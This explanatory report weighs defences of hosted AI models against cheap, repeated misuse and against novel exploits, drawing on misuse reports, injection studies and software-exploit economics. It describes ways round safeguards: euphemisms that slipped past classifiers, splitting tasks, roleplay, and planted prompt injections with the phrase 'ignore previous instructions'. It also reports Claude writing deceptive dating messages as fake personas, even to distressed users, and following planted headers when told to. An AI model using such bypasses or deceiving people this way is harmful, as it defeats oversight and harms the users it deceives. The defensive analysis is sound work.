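# Cheap, high-volume attacks and novel exploits: what defends deployed AI models

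## What is the difference between a high-volume attack and a novel one?

Most people use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, over the internet, without having a copy of the model. They send text to a model running on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and get text back. Whoever runs the model is its provider. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can read, count and block requests, and close accounts.

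Some users want help that providers forbid, such as malware, instructions for a weapon, or a few million messages for a romance scam. A novel attack gets around the provider's safeguards in a way the provider has never seen. A high-volume attack cheaply repeats a method that already works, using automation and often many accounts at once. Providers have to divide limited staff and computing power between the two, and a defence that works well against one can be nearly useless against the other.

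### How people reach a hosted model

The most familiar way to reach a model is a chat product, a website or app where a person logs in and types. Software developers mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests directly. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. The remaining route is a cloud platform, where a company such as Amazon or Google offers the model among its own services. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's notice about one of its strongest models, lists all three.

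How customers buy access to a model affects who watches for abuse. According to AWS (2026), customers of Amazon's cloud business can buy Fable 5 through Amazon's own service, Bedrock, or through a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days for automated checks, with a temporary exemption for some business customers. AWS staff may review what the checks flag, but AWS does not share the stored text with the developer. AWS can also suspend a customer's access.

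An API key identifies an account rather than a person, so anyone who copies the key can use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners.

### What the safeguards are

The first defense is refusal training. Before release, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, such as those for malicious code or fraudulent content.

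Safeguard classifiers are separate systems that screen the traffic around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one classifier reads the incoming prompt and another scores the reply as the model writes it, cutting the reply off if the score crosses a threshold. Attackers got around this by, for instance, having the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the reply. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the reply together with the question. Running it on everything would take too much compute, so a probe (a small calculation on the model's internal signals) screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. In a trial on real traffic,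 the system flagged about one exchange in 2,000.

Account controls make up the rest: rate limits, sign-up and identity checks, warnings, bans, and the monitoring a provider uses to decide where to apply them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a monitoring technique that condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries for each account. It is meant to catch conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation.

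Refusal training and classifiers examine only the current conversation, so a request that looks harmless the first time looks just as harmless the ten-thousandth time. In high-volume abuse, only a safeguard that counts requests across conversations and accounts can detect the repetition.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In a statement on access to its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic acknowledged that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal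 jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They have in mind a novice who wants to make, for example, a chemical weapon, and who cannot check whether an answer is right and needs detailed help at many separate steps. A method that works nearly every time might therefore help the novice much more than a single lucky answer of doubtful accuracy.

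Researchers have to choose a cut-off for calling a jailbreak universal. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and compares it to a reusable key. Cunningham and colleagues used eight target questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They called an attack universal only if it worked on all eight. So whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak in a model depends partly on the testers' cut-off.

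### Novelty and volume are separate dimensions

A commodity attack repeats a known method with little effort, usually by automation. A novel technique is a way past a safeguard that the defender has not seen and has no specific defence against. How new a method is and how often it is used are separate properties, so attacks do not fall on a single scale from crude mass abuse to the lone expert. All four combinations occur, including known methods used rarely and new methods used at high volume.

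The simplest kind of attack is a known method that someone tries once. Pasting an old jailbreak prompt from a forum is one example, and rewording a request after a refusal takes even less skill. Anthropic's misuse report describes a user with links to Chinese local policing who asked Claude for a report on citizens whom the authorities considered a threat to stability. Claude refused, but when the user prompted again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

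Attackers can also use known methods at large scale. A China-based app studio used Claude to operate more than 4,700 invented personas across a network of over 20 dating apps, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic notes that the studio used no novel misuse technique. It got access by rotating through accounts from resellers, which sell access to a model through pools of fake, stolen or borrowed accounts.

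In June 2026, a single report of a new attack led Anthropic to take Fable 5, one of the most heavily guarded models on the market, offline for nearly three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and placed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The bypass was new, but it gave an attacker very little, because Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could reproduce the exploit.

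An attacker can also find a new technique and then use it at high volume. One AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign of illicit distillation, the covert collection of a model's outputs to train another model.

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found for its misuse report, so they can illustrate these combinations but can't show how common each one is.

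The twelve thousand trial requests complicate this distinction, because attackers can find novel exploits by sending many queries. Testers working for Cunningham and colleagues found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in an older classifier system using 695,000 queries, or roughly 53,000 per vulnerability. Limiting how many queries an attacker can make will therefore slow the discovery of new exploits as well as the repetition of known ones.

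Attacks also become less novel over time. Within weeks of Amazon's report, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. But publication also helps attackers, because anyone can then copy a method that took one person real effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes working jailbreaks that software had automatically assembled from parts a person could find in about fifteen minutes on public forums and code repositories. Whether such a combination counts as novel depends much more on what the defender has prepared for than on how clever it is.

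The industry has started to build some of these distinctions into severity ratings. Anthropic proposed to score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A secret technique and a public one with identical effects would therefore get different scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since put forward a similar scheme. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the standard ratings for software flaws. Because these schemes rate jailbreaks, they would be of little use in assessing the dating-app network, which hardly needed one.

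### What the abuser wants

The meaning of volume depends on the aim. Take someone who wants one forbidden answer. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office put themselves in that position and got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms, Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, write. The investigators came away with plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. For an abuser like this, additional requests are additional tries. Models respond with some randomness, and Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, point out that an attacker can simply send the same prompt again until it works. Once it has worked, further requests add nothing, and a ban comes too late to take the answer back. (Where the project has many steps, as with the novice's chemical weapon, "one answer"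 really means dozens, and a ban halfway through could still do some good.)

A scammer or spammer wants a steady stream of output that looks permitted. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for the dating apps in two weeks, to at least 25,000 people. The operator's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. Each message does only a little damage and the harm comes from the volume, so a provider that cuts the volume by half prevents roughly half the damage, even if it never stops the operator for good.

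A reseller, or a lab engaged in illicit distillation, wants output in bulk because one worked solution to a coding problem is worth almost nothing to either of them. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Many such requests would be unobjectionable from an ordinary customer, but they are abusive because of who is collecting the answers and why. The provider can defeat these attacks by making each million exchanges expensive enough, without identifying a forbidden request.

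People can pursue these aims through the same account. One relay that Anthropic uncovered served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft a full grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude's classifiers let the work through because it concerned weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The account itself looked suspicious because its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

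### Where no provider runs the model

Rate limits, monitoring and bans exist only where a provider runs the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it. Once a model's files are published, nobody can recall them. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it. Doing so once took time and deep expertise, but WYSU (2026) reports that it has recently become far easier and more popular.

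The distinction depends on who runs the model, whatever its licence. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can limit and ban them like any other provider. According to Chang and colleagues, Meta tends to release its models expecting whoever deploys them to add moderation. Someone running the model on a private machine has no reason to add it.

A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's engineering help. The finished platform runs on local models inside the service's own systems, and the ban did not affect it.

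Even a hosted defence that works perfectly can do only limited good, because an abuser who is refused can go elsewhere. Some have automated the switch. The developer of one platform for life-science researchers set it up to send a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Blocking a request prevents harm only to the extent that the blocked model is better, cheaper or more convenient than the abuser's next option.

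Within that limit, the provider has to choose where extra defensive effort would prevent more harm. Another month of engineering could go into finding and closing techniques that no attacker has used yet, or into catching high-volume use of known ones. Both options also inconvenience honest customers. The classifier that closed the Amazon bypass also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, and a stricter identity check will turn some legitimate users away.

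## What do people who abuse deployed models actually do?

Most public evidence about the abuse of hosted models comes from providers, who shut down operations and sometimes publish accounts of them. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Anthropic picked these cases for being notable and novel, and warns at the start that they "aren't typical misuse".

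### How a case gets into a threat report

An operation had to be unusual to get into the report, so anyone who treats the cases as a representative sample will overestimate how inventive abusers are. A spammer banned by an automated check within an hour would probably not appear. For one category, activity associated with adversarial state institutions, Anthropic reviewed everything from a 30-day period instead of picking cases. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

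A second bias works in the opposite direction, because providers can report only what they detect. If a new technique gets past every classifier and all the monitoring, they have no case to write up. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm note, adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to escape its monitoring. Misuse elsewhere matters less for the choice between defences, because a provider's rate limits and bans don't affect someone who doesn't use its service.

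An operation can use a novel exploit against its victims without using a new technique against the model. One French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. A group in China's Hunan province ran automated research on network appliances that found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the manufacturer) in a month. These discoveries were about other people's software, and they are not evidence that anyone had found a new way past Claude's safeguards.

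### The dating apps

The dating-app network that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001 achieved a lot without any new technique. Its customers, who were in the United States, swiped through a feed in which three out of four profiles were Claude personas and the fourth was a real person, and they had no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which customers refilled by buying coins in the app.

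Claude held the conversations. In the prompt, the operator instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Other parts of the system faked likes and profile visits, played pre-recorded video when no real person was free, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

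The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited to make the apps convincing. They took live video calls and followed customers back on social media, and the studio paid them for each call, follow and message. They didn't have to write much, because a small model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. Another company's image model produced the avatar pictures.

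Claude wrote 2.36 million messages over the two weeks in April 2026 that Anthropic examined, or about 170,000 a day. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 full-time writers working every day to match it.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude's reasoning identified the harm but it still replied in character, including in some where the customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Better refusal training might have stopped those few, but the rest looked like ordinary companion chat and gave Claude little reason to refuse.

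The studio did work hard to evade app store review. Its apps contained an interface component that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and its developers varied the internal names across more than 20 versions so that similarity checks would not link the versions. It relied on resellers for a rotating supply of Anthropic accounts. Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through broad account-abuse enforcement, which doesn't depend on recognising a dating scam.

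The business wasn't new either. In a case from 2025, someone had set up a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. The later operation was much larger and split the work among several AI providers.

### Familiar ways around a refusal

Other operations in the report did meet refusals, and their operators mostly responded with familiar methods. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. He had more success when he broke the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. A weapons cell in northern Yemen did much the same to get Claude to write rocket guidance software, and concealed the software's purpose. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all.

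Roleplay remains popular too. A China-based operation that compiled government briefings on dissidents told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese state. The operation turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into scored reports, some of which recommended enforcement action. Most people could think of these methods, which are ordinary persuasion. Anthropic picked its cases for novelty, so the fact that so many still relied on ordinary persuasion is fairly strong evidence that it is common among people who abuse models, though the cases would not include cleverer methods that nobody detected.

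OpenAI has reported similar behaviour. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes actors who added AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. One was an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that abusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in an operation. The case studies in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), include romance scams and four covert influence operations.

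The dating-app studio closely fits OpenAI's description. But that description covers how abusers organise their work, and a familiar scam could in principle depend on a new jailbreak. OpenAI's reports are therefore only indirect evidence that abusers use familiar methods.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Case studies can't show how common each kind of abuse is. The best public source for that is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic staff members, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and matches the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of cyberattack techniques.

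Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare tools. About 560 of them (67.3%) used it to write malware, and nearly 65% used it to disguise code or files. Far fewer used it for work inside a victim's network. For example, 54 accounts (6.5%) got help with lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others.

All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted an existing category in the database. The most common techniques changed little over the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. These actors seem to be using AI for familiar kinds of work. Skill made surprisingly little difference to how many techniques they used. The least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study.

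But the fit is perfect partly because of the method, since the database has no category for an AI agent that runs an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues think this autonomy is what sets the most dangerous actors apart. Their main example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors used. Its operators had connected open-source hacking tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and let it carry out successive stages of the attack with little human input. The tools were freely available, but the attackers combined them in a new way.

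The study also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while help with account discovery, which attackers usually do once inside a network, rose by 8.9%.

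Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because these had left enough detail to analyse. An account that Anthropic banned after one crude request would have left very little, so the percentages probably overstate how elaborate the activity was on the average banned account.

The study has a more basic limitation as a guide to choosing between defences. Its database classifies what attackers do to their victims rather than how they get past the model's safeguards, and an attacker can use a brand-new jailbreak to write ordinary malware. A rising risk score therefore doesn't mean that abusers are finding more new ways past the safeguards, but it does mean that each successful account may be doing more harm, which would make catching abusers more valuable whatever method they use.

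### Research attacks and observed attacks

Academic research on attacking machine-learning systems has often assumed an attacker who computes gradients. A gradient is calculated from a model's internals and shows how small changes to an input would alter the output, so someone who wants to get a malicious file past a detector can use it to work out which changes will help most. At a seminar in 2022, people from industry told Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues that "real attackers guess." The group's paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, published in February 2023, argued that attackers outside the laboratory use whatever method takes the least effort.

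The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by an attack that used gradients. They then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the others, they found evasion tricks known for decades.

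Apruzzese and colleagues drew evidence about the effort attacks take from a 2021 contest, in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort in queries, which favours the winner, but a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

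The evidence has gaps. An incident database will miss an attack that nobody noticed, and the phishing data came from one company. The researchers' own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". The claim that they don't also appears in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, which uses it to argue against expensive defences that guard only against gradient attacks. But the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it adds no independent evidence.

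The literal claim is almost trivially true of hosted language models, because a customer who gets only text back can't compute the model's gradients. He could, however, compute them on an open-weight model and hope the resulting attack also works on the hosted one. The economic argument behind the claim is more useful, and most of the 2026 cases fit it. The dating-app studio had no reason to use a jailbreak when a plain companion prompt worked. A Russian-speaking criminal who had tricked one AI company's automated testing system into revealing credentials then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one method that worked with slight changes.

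Two kinds of case fit this pattern less well. First, some of the labs behind distillation campaigns searched systematically for new ways to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, because they stood to gain a great deal from one that worked. Second, AI is making this sort of search easier. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until none did. The agents were still guessing, without computing gradients, but they did so around the clock. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, and each guess takes very little effort, some of them will find new techniques by trial and error.

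### Instructions planted in bulk

In all these cases the abuser was the person using the model or had taken over someone's access to it. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for someone else's AI system to read it. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, explains that this can work because the model receives the user's request and the outside content as one stream of text. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a page, for example, nothing marks which part of the text the model should obey.

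Planting instructions in bulk is easy, because a site's owner can add the same sentence to every page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, it found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 sites.

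Two more search services brought the total to 15,387. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common one was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

Most of these injections had nothing to do with crime. The sites' own operators wrote about 80% of those found in the crawl. Across the whole collection, roughly 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,000 were meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. About 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation, including 48 that promoted a job candidate to AI screening software. Only 13 were meant to steal data.

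They also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models complied at most 8% of the time. The 8% rate came from smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

A search for known phrases will find familiar injections, so the method explains some of the repetitiveness. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that they may have missed disguised and non-English text and that their count is a lower bound. Google ran a separate scan for known patterns, then used a language model and human reviewers to check the results. It also found mostly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI away, and it saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. However,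 malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more numerous and sophisticated as AI systems become more valuable targets.

The newest measurements still show few serious attempts. Andrews scanned 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl for instructions in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. She found injection attempts from 30 sites, of which 22 were pranks. A week later her company, Signals Corps, published a scan of llms.txt files, which sites write for AI readers, and found attempts on two of 113,457 sites. These low numbers are only modestly reassuring when an agent can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant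 to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Account controls are close to useless here, because the attacker is a third party who doesn't need an account with the provider. The request that triggers the attack comes from an honest customer with a valid payment card and an ordinary history. The customer's usage is normal, so rate limits don't stop it, and a ban would punish the victim. Detecting coordinated accounts doesn't help either, because the accounts belong to unrelated people who happened to read a poisoned page.

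The provider has to deal with the content instead. It can train the model to treat web text as information rather than instructions, screen what the agent reads, and require the user's approval before a payment. Repetition helps the defender here, because a filter that recognises a few dozen templates would catch most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, at least until the people who wrote them changed the wording.

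The user's instructions can undo some of this protection. In October 2026, Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code. The models detected the headers she had planted and by default did not follow them. But when she asked them to do whatever the site directed, they followed the headers in seven of nine runs.

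## What does ordinary computer security show about known and new weaknesses?

Software companies have had to choose between defending against known and new weaknesses for decades, and they keep better records than AI providers do. A public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each disclosed flaw a number, and security companies track which of those flaws attackers use. Attackers use a small share of the available flaws, and they keep using some for years. This is the main evidence for the claim that common attacks cause most of the damage, although it counts attacks and exploited flaws rather than damage.

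### Why attackers reuse old exploits

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) proposes that attackers put off getting new exploits, whereas much security advice assumes they will sooner or later exploit every flaw. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Writing a reliable one takes skilled work that someone must pay for in advance, but running it against more machines then costs almost nothing. An attacker will therefore keep using an exploit while enough machines remain vulnerable, and will get a new one only when the old one is no longer profitable.

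The model concerns mass attackers, who mostly buy or rent exploits from a shared pool and rarely write their own. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) calls attacks "commodified" when they come from an existing mechanism like this.

An attacker earns less from an exploit as people patch their machines. If a fraction θ of N machines is vulnerable at the start and owners patch at rate λ, then Nθe^(−λt) machines are still vulnerable after time t. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which it took more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. At that pace, an exploit that worked on a million machines would still work on at least 100,000 half a year later.

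The attacker's best time to switch to a new exploit is

T = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − (δ/(λ+δ)) · M ]

where C is the cost of building the new exploit, r is the income from each compromised machine, M is the number of extra machines the new exploit would reach, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. C/r is then the number of machines it takes to pay for the exploit. The wait is longer if the exploit costs more and shorter if it reaches many new machines. A second flaw in the same version of a program reaches no new machines, so there is little reason to exploit it. Faster patching also lengthens the wait, because the new exploit would earn money for less time. The formula is more useful for these directions than for exact dates.

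Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from the security company Symantec that covered more than a million computers for up to three years and ended in 2013. The records gave them 2.3 million observations of successive attacks on similar machines. In every type of software, the most common pattern was a repeat attack on the same flaw. A second attack was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one if it came within about 800 days of the first. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the study, estimated an exploit's life at about two years.

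In one clear exception, attackers exploited two separate flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts they should almost never do. But the code for one exploit was essentially the other rearranged, with different variable names, so the extra exploit took almost no extra work and the exception fits the model. It also suggests that attackers would exploit every flaw if each exploit took as little work. Allodi and colleagues note that the attacker who exploits everything is a special case of the model, when C falls to zero.

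The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, though the researchers doubt this because underground markets have many competing sellers. Symantec's records contain only attacks that its products recognised, so they probably undercount new ones. The study also excludes the specialised groups that build attacks for particular victims. These groups launch a small share of all attacks, but one successful attack on a power company or a ministry could do more harm than infecting thousands of home computers.

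### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many of them have terrible passwords. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft tried to explain why. Security experts often reason that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link, which is true when an attacker is determined to break into one particular account and needs just one gap. But a criminal who attacks a million people has to put effort into all of them and earns money only from the attacks that succeed, so the attacks must be profitable on average.

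Their example is a bank customer whose dog's name would open the account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $1 to find out each dog's name and that one name in 10,000 opens an account worth $1,000. A million names would cost $1 million and bring in $100,000. The attack would work on some customers, but anyone who tried it at scale would lose money.

Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that a scalable attack takes about the same effort however many people it is aimed at, while a targeted attack takes effort for each one. Scalable attacks reach far more people, so a targeted attacker can compete only by identifying and attacking victims who are worth much more than average.

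This argument is about profit, so it hardly applies to spies, hacktivists or someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a model. It also depends on the price of labour, which language models reduce. If a model could find each dog's name for one cent, the same attack would make $90,000. The dating-app studio made a similar saving by using Claude instead of hundreds of paid writers.

### What attackers exploit in 2026

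*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another count, which runs slightly lower than VulnCheck's, gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) calculates that percentage by dividing the number of flaws newly found to be exploited in a period by the number published in that period. In the first half of 2026, there were 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, but the number of published flaws grew by 45%. The percentage has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number of newly exploited ones. Many of the 495 flaws also date from earlier years.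 Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, doesn't calculate this percentage, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

The timing of exploitation is more informative about known and new weaknesses. For 116 of the 495 flaws (23%), VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published. For another 231, the first evidence came within a year of publication. For the remaining 148 (30%), it came after more than a year, including 55 cases where it came after more than four years. The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

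Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* seems to contradict this. It estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. But VulnCheck counts from publication of the CVE, while Google counts from release of the patch. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months can also pull the mean below zero while the median stays well above it. New flaws clearly matter, but in VulnCheck's broader collection, about three quarters of flaws were first known to be exploited after publication.

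Attacks often begin once a flaw is published. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system, and set up vulnerable copies as bait. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the bait machines recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. Attackers also keep trying old flaws. In the first week of September 2026, the sensors behind Zero Day Clock detected attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

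AI seems to be speeding up this reuse. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. A patch shows attackers where to look, and one of Google's analysts thought they might find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch than to search for an unknown flaw.

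### When finding outruns fixing

Defenders use AI to look for flaws too, but someone still has to check and repair what it finds. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models for this purpose. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 appeared in Anthropic's public ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck removed the duplicates and withdrawn entries, which left 5,276. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger marked 217 of these as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the programs' maintainers and had not yet reported the other 193.

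The gap between findings and fixes is widening. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and chose the less flattering of two figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. That is still a small number compared with the 5,087 findings Anthropic says it has reported.

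Many reports also turn out to be wrong or trivial, and checking them takes time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Poireault writes that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them by early November, and that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic has acknowledged that its capacity for human checking is a bottleneck.

An AI provider that uses automated red teaming could run into the same problem, with a growing list of jailbreaks and too few people to work out which matter. But it would own the system that needs fixing, whereas Anthropic's reports went to 680 software projects, each with its own maintainers and priorities.

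### How far the comparison holds for AI models

That ownership undermines part of the analogy. Old software exploits keep working because millions of people are slow to patch. A hosted model has no unpatched copies on customers' machines, so when its provider changes a safeguard, the change can reach every user at once. A jailbreak that the provider knows about and can block should last far less than 800 days. The abuser then needs a new one, which will also earn money only until the provider notices it. Under the work-averse model, many abusers won't think this is worth the effort and will prefer abuse that needs no jailbreak, as the dating-app studio did. So the software evidence supports the general claim that attackers avoid unnecessary work, but its figures for how long old exploits survive don't apply to hosted models.

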